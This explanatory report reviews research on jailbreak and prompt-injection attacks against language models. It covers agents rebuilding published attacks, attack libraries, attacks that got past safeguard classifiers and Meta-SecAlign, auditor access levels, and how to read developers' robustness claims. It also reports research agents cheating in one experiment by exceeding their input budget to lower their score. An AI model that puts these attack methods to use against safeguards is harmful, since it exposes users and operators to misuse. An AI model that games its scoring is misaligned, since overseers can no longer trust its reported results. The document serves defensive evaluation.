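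*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lets the attacker adapt. Language models attack AI agents over several turns of conversation, in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates are low for adaptive attacks, but Opus had a serious weakness in one scenario, where the attacks succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The project released its attack programs and 945 transcripts, so outsiders can repeat the test or add stronger attackers. Skilled people might do better than the language models used as attackers.

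No published jailbreak defense in these re-tests kept its claimed robustness. The most promising results come from a different kind of design, which Nasr and colleagues left out of their study. In "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL, an AI agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted data. Planted text cannot change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the team's scenarios. Such an agent can do fewer jobs, because many tasks require it to read something before deciding what to do next. The design protects only against prompt injection, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and the plan is made to carry out the user's request.

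## Experiments on what released attack code adds

None of the re-tests compared people who had an attack's code with equally skilled people who had only its description. Experiments with AI agents (language models that can run programs, read the results and try again) come closer to that comparison, because researchers can run the same agent twice and change only what it starts with.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

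*Jailbreak Foundry* used agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks, none of which needs the target's gradients. The agents could read both the paper and official code for 22 attacks, but only the paper for the other 8. Separate language models planned, wrote and checked each program. This took 28 minutes per attack on average, and 82% of the runs finished within an hour. The team then tested each rebuilt attack on the target model used in the original paper, with the original scoring method where practical.

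On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the published ones. This average understates the differences, because scores above the published ones cancel out scores below them. Ignoring direction, the average gap was nearly 6 points, and individual gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. The overall average also hides a difference between the two groups, which this report recalculated from the individual scores.

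| What the agents had | Attacks | Mean published success | Mean rebuilt success | Mean gap | Attacks that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 22 | 81.8% | 83.8% | +1.97 points | 8 |
| Paper only | 8 | 90.0% | 85.6% | −4.45 points | 6 |

The missing code may not explain all of this difference. The paper-only attacks had higher published scores, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall. For three of the eight, people judged the original results but the team used a language model to judge its own. It made no such substitution for the other 22. The positive average for the group with code also depends heavily on four attacks whose reproductions beat the published scores by more than 13 points. The median gap in that group was only about half a point. The team attributes the largest improvement partly to more reliable retries, so its version of that attack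 was stronger than the original, not a faithful copy.

Even so, the agents turned eight papers into attacks that succeeded 86% of the time on average, without any official code.

### The same attack with and without its code

*Jailbreak Foundry* makes a cleaner comparison in a second experiment. For five attacks with public code, the agents rebuilt each attack twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and code. Mean success was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% reported in the original papers.

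The table breaks this down by attack. The paper-only figures come from subtracting each reported gain from the score with code, so they are approximate. (The five gains average 20.8 points, although the two means differ by 19.8.)

| Kind of attack | Lines of code in the copy | Published success | Paper only | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 118 | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Repeated attempts, guided by the model's replies | 501 | 82% | 82% | 87% |
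| Single attempt, first variant | 665 | 48% | 54% | 64% |
| Single attempt, second variant | 665 | 68% | 53% | 88% |
| Several turns of conversation, guided by the model's replies | 1,385 | 100% | 51% | 100% |

For three of the five attacks, the paper alone was enough to match the published score or come within a point of it. The other two fell well short, and the attack with the longest program lost about half its strength. The team concluded that official code mostly supplies small details that papers leave out, such as default settings and the exact format of messages, and that the effects of these details add up in complicated attacks.

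Five attacks are a small sample, and the team did not choose them at random. It picked recent methods, those that had most exceeded their published scores in the main test, and one older attack. Since all of those high-scoring attacks had been rebuilt with code, this choice probably makes code look more valuable than it usually is. The language models could also have seen some of the public code during training, which would raise the paper-only scores and make code look less valuable.

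A weak copy of an attack is a bigger problem for a tester than for an attacker. Someone who tested a defense with a copy of the longest attack built only from its paper could in good faith report a success rate of about 50%, when the real attack succeeds every time. An attacker with the same copy can try again or switch to another request.

Agents can close part of the gap if they know the published score. When a copy scored more than 10 points below the published result, the *Jailbreak Foundry* team sent a second, longer-running agent to find out why. For six such attacks, the average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. Even if researchers keep their code private, an agent can use their published success rate to check whether its copy is still too weak.

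The quality of the agent also matters. When the team used a different model, Kimi K2.5, for planning, success on the longest attack fell from 100% to 46%, while a simple attack rebuilt from its paper did slightly better than before.

### What agents could do in early 2025

Older agents gained much less from published research. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to write programs that broke 75 implementations of image-classifier defenses. Of these, 51 were real research code and 24 were versions Google researchers had rewritten for a self-study course. A defense counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to less than half the normal level.

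Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but 13% of the real ones. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Most attempts on real code failed before the attack itself began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses into a form it could query, obtained gradients from 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

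Carlini and colleagues also gave the model the published paper describing how a defense had been broken, but the model's success rate did not improve significantly. Agents of that generation gained little from a description because they could not yet turn it into a program that ran against someone else's messy code. The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* were newer and had an easier job, since most of the attacks there are short programs that only send text.

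Released code can also stop working. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could reproduce only 46.

### A library of 33 earlier attacks

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether earlier attacks help agents invent better ones. Its agents designed white-box attack programs in the same family as GCG. An agent proposed a method, coded it, ran it within a fixed computing budget, read the score and tried again, typically for about 100 rounds.

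The score was a loss, which measures how far a method is from forcing a model to produce a chosen text. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce exactly that text, and it rises as the text becomes less likely. The scale is logarithmic, so lowering the loss by 2 makes the text at least seven times as likely. The chosen texts in this experiment were random strings, so the loss measures how well the method searches and has nothing to do with harmful content.

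Some agents started with the code and scores of 33 earlier methods. Others started with only GCG but could use the internet. The best loss for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 without it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. The strongest earlier method had a loss of 3.78 as published and 1.70 after automatic tuning.

The agents without the library still had one working attack, and Opus found another published method online and used it, so the experiment may understate what public research as a whole contributed. The library also included each method's results, and the experiment does not separate their value from that of the code. The losses above are for the texts that the agents practiced on. On new texts, the agents with the library had losses of 0.26 and 2.10.

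The researchers traced how the agents' methods developed and found that most of the progress came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings, while new ideas were rare. That explains why the library helped so much, and it suggests that each released attack can strengthen later ones even after defenders have learned to stop it.

### Results against two defended models

*Claudini* also tested the approach on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI, using 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not practiced on. The best earlier method got 48% of them past the classifier. The agents' best methods from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past it. Each run's best method was chosen by its results on those same 40 requests, which probably raises the figures a little. An attacker would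 still have to get a useful answer from the model behind the classifier.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign, a model hardened against prompt injection, whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Against the larger version, the agents' best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases. These methods had been developed on unrelated models with random texts and were not adapted to this defense. The attacker only had to make the model print one harmless word, which is probably easier than getting an agent to misuse someone's email.

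The more important figure for the debate over public code is 82%, the success rate of the best earlier method after a standard tuning program adjusted its settings. Anyone with the model's weights could have reached it using only published methods. A fairly mechanical test would probably have exposed the weakness that was not apparent from the 2% figure.

### When the attacker needs the library less

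The advantage of a ready-made library may shrink as agents improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents at Google DeepMind search for prompt injections, sharing notes and comparing their best results. Some began with a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, each with successful examples. The table shows how often the groups succeeded within 150 attempts against Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 100 simulated tasks.

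| Strategies available to the agents | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 65% |
| Prepared library | 27% | 66% |
| None at first, with successes added along the way | 39% | 95% |

The library tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but made almost no difference to the stronger one's. Both did even better when they could learn from their own successes. The library contained strategies rather than programs and came from attacks on an older model, so a library of current attack code might help a strong agent more. But if the pattern holds, releasing attacks mainly helps people who cannot use the best models, including many academic defenders and many criminals.

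The same report shows how little public code exists for this kind of test. Kurakin and colleagues write that most researchers withhold their adaptive attackers out of legitimate concern about misuse. They found one that outsiders could run, from Meta's Prompt Siren project. It succeeded in 2 of 80 tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a tester who relied on it would have reported a 2.5% success rate. Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker succeeded in 6 of the same tasks with only 25 queries each. In their main test, their strongest attacker succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 tasks, although that test used different tasks and switched off the protections outside the model.

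*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that generates injections to suit each defense, with the aim of making adaptive testing easier to repeat. Its attacks succeeded far more often against many defenses than the fixed attacks in older benchmarks did, but some defenses still helped, especially those built into the system around the model.

### Who gains when researchers release an attack

Released attacks strengthen testing by giving agents working parts to combine, but an attacker's agent can use them too. *Claudini* releases everything its agents found and argues that the risk is small, because the methods need a model's gradients and are not a large step beyond existing attacks, and because keeping weaknesses quiet helps only the attackers who would find them anyway. The need for gradients is less of a barrier when a company protects its product with an open-weight safeguard classifier, since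 an attacker can download the same classifier and use its gradients to prepare inputs in advance.

Withholding code no longer prevents much if the paper describes the attack completely. For the simpler attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, it would have delayed an attacker with good agents by about half an hour. For the most complicated ones, it would have caused a longer delay or left the attacker with a weaker copy. None of these experiments gave agents a paper that deliberately leaves out details, as the one by Davies and colleagues does, so nobody knows whether agents could reproduce that attack faster than the human researcher who needed weeks.

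Being able to rebuild attacks easily also weakens the case for releasing code, since defenders can use the same agents and have less excuse for not testing. Without released code, though, they would still lack a reference version to check whether their own copy is at full strength.

The evidence on harm comes mostly from older targets. In 28 of the 30 *Jailbreak Foundry* comparisons, the target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. *Jailbreak Foundry* also ran all 30 attacks on ten models under one scoring method. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.5% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9% against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Against GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. A tester who had used only one of the six that failed would have recorded no successes, so a broad public collection is more useful to a tester than any one attack in it.

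### Agents as a minimum test

*Claudini* proposes that attacks developed by research agents become "the minimum bar" for evaluating a defense, and that nobody should believe a defense is robust if it fails against them. This is a sound way to refute robustness claims, and it would have caught the problem with Meta-SecAlign. It would also spare defenders from designing an adaptive attack by hand.

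Surviving such a test would be harder to interpret, because the agents differed a great deal. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from China, did worse than the best tuned older method, while Kimi K2.6, another open model, roughly matched Opus. The two runs in the safeguard experiment also arrived at different attacks. A claim that a defense survived testing by agents therefore means little unless the defender names the agent, its starting library and its budget.

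Agents also cheat. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began breaking the rules to improve its score, for example by using a longer input than the budget allowed and starting each attempt from the previous best result. GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. These tricks lowered the loss without producing a better attack, and the researchers caught them by reading the agents' work and testing on new targets. Undetected, they can make a defense look weaker than it is, as the faulty attack on Ensemble everything everywhere did.

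## Releasing the code and weights of the defense

Attack code is of little use to people who cannot run it on the defense they want to test. Schwinn and Geisler could re-test Circuit Breakers only because its designers had released the weights, and RobustBench stores checkpoints of image defenses so that anyone can attack them. Commercial systems are usually less open. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers can often only send queries, and the developer decides whether to allow that.

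### Five levels of access

The table lists the tests that outsiders can run at each level of access. It draws on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

| What outsiders have | Tests they can run | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Rebuild the defense and attack the copy | The copy may be weaker or stronger than the original |
| Code | Look for mistakes in the defense and its evaluation; run or retrain it | A retrained model may differ from the one in the paper |
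| Checkpoint | Search with gradients, alter the model's internal activity, retrain it, query it without limit | The deployed system may have other layers |
| Queries that return scores | Search guided by the scores | No gradients |
| Queries that return only answers | Attack by hand, try inputs prepared on another model, search using the answers | Little sign of how close a failed attempt came |

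A defense's paper can help an attacker even without the code or weights. In their reinforcement-learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methods section of each defense's paper.

With the code, outsiders can also find mistakes in an evaluation without running anything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines attacks that hide a forbidden request in an image and send it with harmless-looking text. It inspects the code of a widely used benchmark for these attacks and finds the plain request stored next to the harmless text, with no label to tell them apart. A tester could easily give the defense the plain request by mistake and then credit the defense with detecting something a real attacker would never send.

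The most useful release depends on the defense. Spotlighting only adds markers and instructions to the input, so the code is the whole defense. Circuit Breakers changes a model's weights, so outsiders with only the code would have to retrain the model and could end up with a different one.

The advantage of queries over a checkpoint is that they reach the system people actually use. Partly for this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least query access. However, Casper and colleagues point out that queries do not let testers study a filter separately from the model behind it. If an attack fails, the tester may not know which layer stopped it, or whether a small change would have got it past that layer.

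### How far secrecy protected MELON and Model Armor

MELON relies on attackers not knowing the substitute request in its hidden second run. When Nasr and colleagues tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, knowing the defense raised their search's success rate from 76% to 95%. The search always succeeded without any defense, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 5% when the attacker did. About four fifths of its protection therefore came from secrecy.

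This comparison covers one model and about 80 test cases, and the search's results vary between runs. The informed attacker had both the paper and the implementation, so the result does not show which helped. Nasr and colleagues also reported no results for an attacker who knew the method but not the wording of the substitute request, which a defender could easily change.

Their contest gives some idea of how secrecy affects human attackers. The organizers did not tell contestants that a defense might be in place. On the one task that tested MELON, the success rate of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on fell from 11.1% without the defense to 0.4% with it. Against GPT-5 with low reasoning, it rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Contestants still found 69 successful injections against MELON.

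Model Armor, Google's filter, is proprietary, so the search could only send it text and read its decision and confidence score. The table shows how the search did against four protected models and the share of ordinary tasks each model completed.

| Protected model | Attack success without Model Armor | Attack success with Model Armor | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
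| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | 74% and 59% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 100% | 82% | 57% and 51% |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70 billion weights | 96% | 82% | 73% and 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 56% | 72% and 61% |

Model Armor lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 19 points, but attackers still got past it even though its design and weights were secret. PIGuard, which is not proprietary, did better with all four models. Nasr and colleagues attacked both filters in the same way, using scores but no gradients, so their results do not show how much worse Model Armor would have done if the attackers had had its weights.

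They also did not repeat the attack without the scores. A product that uses Model Armor could hide the scores from its users, which would probably slow an attacker. But UK AISI's attack on other safeguard classifiers needed only to know whether the classifier had blocked an input, so hiding the scores is unlikely to be enough.

Secrecy can therefore be worth keeping as an extra obstacle, especially against people who attack by hand. But a success rate measured against attackers who don't know the design depends on the secrecy as well as the defense, and may no longer hold once the design leaks.

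### What defenders publish

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, does not require authors to release code. It asks for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" in its guidelines, which are reproduced in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025). Detailed instructions, a checkpoint or access to a hosted model can meet this request. Nasr and colleagues ask for both the code and an easy way for people to attack the defense by hand.

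Repeating a published test does not show how a defense holds up against new attacks. A reader who repeated the static test of Meta-SecAlign would have confirmed the 2% success rate but learned nothing about the 96%. The records that Chao and colleagues collect in JailbreakBench have the same limit. Outsiders can use them to check the scoring, but they need the defense itself to try a new attack.

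Nobody seems to have counted how many jailbreak-defense papers release code or weights. The survey *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts 45 safeguards by six properties, but release is not one of them. One property is whether a safeguard can protect a model whose weights are private, which is separate from whether the safeguard itself is available to outsiders.

The closest counts of released code come from related fields. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a study by Olszewski and colleagues, who spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI in security published at four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298, or 40%, came with code or data. The researchers could run 46% of those, or about 18% of all the papers.

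More recent research on using language models to find and confirm software flaws does somewhat better. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, found publicly reachable code or data for 59 of 104 papers. He ran a sample of 18 of these, and 10 completed the process their papers described, or 11 after he repaired the software setup. If the sample is typical, outsiders could run the released work from about a third of the 104 papers. The rate for jailbreak defenses could be higher or lower, but both counts suggest that a link to code is much more common than code that runs.

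Some defense papers promise code that is not yet available. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) cites a repository to guarantee reproducibility but says the repository will be available "shortly". *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak detector, answers "No" to the standard question about open code and plans a later release. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) publishes its safeguards and their exact thresholds, its two attack programs, and the prompts those programs found, arguing that nobody could audit the results otherwise.

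These examples don't show how common either practice is. But a delay matters even if the team eventually releases the code, because readers and reviewers may accept a robustness claim before anyone outside the team can attack the defense.

### Open-weight safeguard classifiers

Some companies publish safeguard classifiers, which give outsiders much better access than a company's own products do. *RSafe* (2025) compares three open ones, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with two closed services from OpenAI.

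In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion weights. The operator writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a piece of text breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the release as a preview intended to get feedback from safety researchers and others.

The jailbreak test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and checked whether the models gave unsafe answers as chatbots. OpenAI advises against using them as chatbots but ran the test because someone might. The test did not measure whether a jailbreak could make the models misclassify harmful text, which is what matters when they act as filters, so outsiders were left to test that. In the *Claudini* experiments, agents with the weights of the smaller model developed attacks that got more weapons-related requests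 past it than earlier methods did.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) also tested the smaller model against several existing jailbreak attacks. The model did better than Llama Guard but worse than the paper's own defense. The comparison is useful, but it comes from a competitor that wrote the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used Llama Guard to judge the results.

The policy is part of what an outsider tests, since a jailbreak that works under one policy might fail under another. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for the model in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. Testers who use the same policy and checkpoint can compare their results directly, and those results also apply to any product that uses both unchanged.

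### Offline attacks and copies that differ

Attackers benefit from open weights too. They can search for working inputs on their own computers for as long as they like, without the company seeing any queries or closing an account. They then send only the finished inputs to the deployed system. Wang and colleagues note that inputs found with GCG can transfer from one model to another, so the open model need not be identical to the deployed one.

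Open weights also let attackers change the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that attackers can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot control who uses it or filter its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company retrained the larger model as an attacker might and concluded that it still did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. OpenAI applied the same conclusion to the safeguard versions, which it trained without extra data on biology or cybersecurity.

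That test measures what the model can do once its refusals are gone. But the main danger with a classifier is that attackers learn what it fails to detect and use that knowledge against products that rely on it. Removing the safeguards from a local copy of a classifier does not affect the copy that protects someone else's chatbot.

Another objection is that the released model may not match the deployed system. OpenAI uses an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which classified text correctly under several policies at once 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the larger released model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, and 43.6% for the smaller one, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On two public tests the gap was two points or less. OpenAI also uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not have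 to wait. Outsiders who attack gpt-oss-safeguard therefore test neither the deployed model nor the rest of the system.

A useful release has to specify the model's version and precision as well as its name, because resistance to jailbreaks can depend on both. In experiments, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found that this resistance changed with the version and with quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The paper also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. More than a fifth failed to identify the exact model version, and more than a fifth drew conclusions from models that might not represent the ones in use.

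The two objections weaken each other. If attacks prepared on the released copy also work on the deployed system, the copy is good for testing, but releasing it is dangerous. If they don't, releasing the copy is safer, but the public learns less about the product by attacking it. The outside tests of gpt-oss-safeguard described here were run only on the released model, so they don't show how well attacks on it transfer to deployed systems. A company that deploys an open classifier unchanged is the most exposed, because attackers can prepare on the same model it uses, but it also learns the most from outsiders' tests.

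### Supervised and time-limited access

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their defenses closed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that testers could infer details of a model's design from its numerical scores. Testers with access to safeguard classifiers could learn how to get past them, and testers who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising testers also takes staff time.

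Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of everything a tester does and secure rooms on the company's premises. They also suggest shared standards and a single contact person to reduce the work.

The best arrangement for attack code is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run programs on the model remotely, including gradient-based searches, but cannot copy the weights. An outsider could then run a public attack program against a private defense but could not copy the defense to study it offline. This would meet much of the transfer objection, though testers would still keep any inputs that worked. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access to model internals is still very limited. Charnock and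 colleagues add that some privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large models, and that some require every party to be online at once.

Time limits can undo much of the benefit. The safety evaluator Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company researcher needed several weeks just to reproduce UK AISI's attack on safeguard classifiers. A tester with only a few days would probably have to rely on existing attacks, so a good library of public code would be more valuable, but the tester would have little time to adapt it. Charnock and colleagues describe longer evaluations, of more than 20 business days, and recommend keeping the tested version available after newer ones replace it so that others can repeat the test.

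Under supervised access, the company still chooses the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Readers then cannot judge how skilled the assessors were. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods.

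## Developers' robustness claims based on undisclosed attacks

Readers need to know what access a company's own testers had and what methods they used, just as they do for outside auditors. Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, a safety document released with the model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the attacks and outsiders don't have them, so readers have to judge how hard the tests were from OpenAI's description.

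### Six questions for a jailbreak result

A reader can learn most of what matters about a result by asking six questions:

1. Does the report name the attack? If so, readers can look up which defenses it has beaten before.
2. Who ran it? Developers benefit from good scores, and outside testers often depend on developers for access.
3. What access and budget did the attacker have? A defense that survives ten attempts may fail on the hundredth.
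4. Which version of the system did the testers attack? They may have tested the model alone or with its safeguard classifiers, and the company may have changed either one since.
5. How did the testers judge success? A judge's mistakes can raise or lower the score.
6. Can an outsider repeat the test? If not, readers have only the tester's word.

Grading errors affected the jailbreak results for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI tested the model with an adaptation of StrongReject, a public academic benchmark. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to its grader and the rest to what seemed to be a real decline in how the model handled some illicit requests. Without that explanation, readers would have attributed the whole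 drop of nearly 10 points to lost robustness.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The table covers two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) and one claim from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026). The Anthropic entries describe the cybersecurity part of the card's executive summary.

| Question | Astra, fixed prompts | Astra, attacks over several turns | Fable 5.1, summary |
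|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "High refusal rates" on biology, violence and cyber prompts | Better than earlier models | No evidence found of a "critical severity jailbreak" |
| Attack | Prompts written by attacker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red | Attacker models from in-house red-teaming | Not named |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Access and budget | Fixed set of prompts | Attackers read each answer and adjust; results for a range of budgets | Not stated |
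| System | Model without production safeguards | Model without production safeguards | Model with its safeguards |
| Judging | Whether the model refused unsafe help | Whether the answer could meaningfully help with a harmful request | Severity rating |
| Can an outsider repeat it? | No | No | No |

OpenAI answers more of the questions, but a summary has little room for methods. Anthropic's cards can be more detailed. For example, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat.

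The two companies also tested different things. OpenAI attacked the model alone and says its classifiers make a jailbreak much harder in production, so its scores probably understate how well the product resists attack. Anthropic's claim is about the whole system but is limited to "critical" jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, recently published a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, and "critical" probably refers to its top level. If so, Anthropic could have found many less severe jailbreaks without contradicting its summary.

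Companies also publish headline figures that are not attack success rates at all, or that cover a single attack:

- After the June dispute over Fable 5, the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique at issue "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports. This shows that the repair worked, but it gives little information about attackers who change their technique.
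- OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' did. A stricter filter would block more attacks, but it would also block more harmless requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of ordinary users.
- Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, released in November, has safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1 but blocks about 55% fewer requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Users will notice if the model blocks less. They have no easy way to check that it is still as robust.

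Developers do publish unfavorable results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models that resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported this plainly and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A company that only wanted good publicity could have left out the decline, since no outsider could have measured it in the same way. But changing which requests the models refuse is different from making them harder to trick, because it can reduce successful attacks by blocking more requests, including legitimate ones.

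### Why near-zero rates are not comparable

Companies count attempts differently. In its prompt-injection tests, OpenAI reports the share of queries on which the defense held, which rose to 99.79% for Astra from 96.23%. Suppose the remaining 0.21% applied equally and independently to every attempt. An attacker with 200 attempts, the number in Anthropic's campaigns, would then succeed at least once with probability

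1 − 0.9979²⁰⁰ ≈ 34%.

One company could report 0.21% and another 34% for the same model, and both would be right. The real figure could be higher or lower, because failures usually cluster in a few weak spots. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test avoids the problem by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt, and by reporting how the result changes as the attacker's budget grows.

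How testers collect prompts matters as much as how they count results. OpenAI's attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to jailbreak GPT models, and the company says it expected older models to do badly on them. Choosing prompts this way exaggerates progress. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of a large pool of jailbreak prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that jailbroke the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one about 90%, although the two are equally robust. If OpenAI built its cyber tests this way, some of the gap between 59% and 91.5% comes from the choice of prompts.

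The subject of the requests can change the result even more. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the speaker's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Companies put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so strong robustness results in a model's system card can be consistent with strangers posting its toxic answers soon after release.

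The tests also change over time. OpenAI warns that scores in older cards are generally not comparable with those in newer ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It has retired two prompt-injection tests that recent models nearly always pass. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated a test suite on tracking and surveillance to keep up with attackers. Replacing easy tests is good practice, but it prevents direct comparison with earlier results.

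Even comparisons between results a month apart are uncertain for this reason. OpenAI released a card for GPT-6 Sol on October 7. The journalist 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that the model scored 97.13% on indirect prompt injection. That would put it between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but only if the attackers and the grader had stayed the same since September.

### Updates under the same name

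Rando and colleagues point out that developers often respond to a newly reported attack by adding a filter or training the model against it. This protects users, but if the patch stops only the reported prompts, the measured attack success rate falls to zero while the worst-case rate barely changes.

Some updates are public but still confusing. In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions under the same names. OpenAI's documents distinguish the versions by month of release. If an outsider reports a jailbreak of "GPT-5.6 Sol" without naming the product and the month, readers can't tell which version failed.

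A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model. Fable 5 came back in July with a classifier that it did not have at launch. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, so someone testing Fable on a forbidden biology request may be reading an answer from Opus.

A model's safety behavior also depends on where a user reaches it. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives standing safety instructions, than through the API without them. OpenAI can also make Astra more cautious with users it flags as potentially high-risk. It could well flag a tester who sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts from one account, and the tester would then face a stricter system than a new user does.

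These changes also affect the comparisons inside a system card. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. It does keep a public log of changes to the Astra card, which it used in September to correct a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong configuration.

### When test attacks resemble training attacks

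In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI reported good scores on its two prompt-injection test sets but wrote that both were splits of its training data, so the scores did not show how the model would handle new attacks.

The jailbreak tests for Astra are better. OpenAI used one group of attacker models to help produce training data and held out another attacker, which wrote half of the fixed prompts. Separate scores for the two halves would be more informative than the combined score. If the 91.5% on cyber requests came from a set like this, the model might have refused 91.5% of each half, or 99% of the familiar prompts and 84% of the unfamiliar ones. In the second case, an attacker with a new method would have a much better chance than the combined score implies.

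OpenAI says that the attackers in its multi-turn test were also held out and were quite different from those used in training. Astra's improvement against them is the best evidence in the card that its robustness carries over to new attacks. However, outsiders can't check how different they were, and one company's training and test attackers may have similarities that a criminal's attacks would not share.

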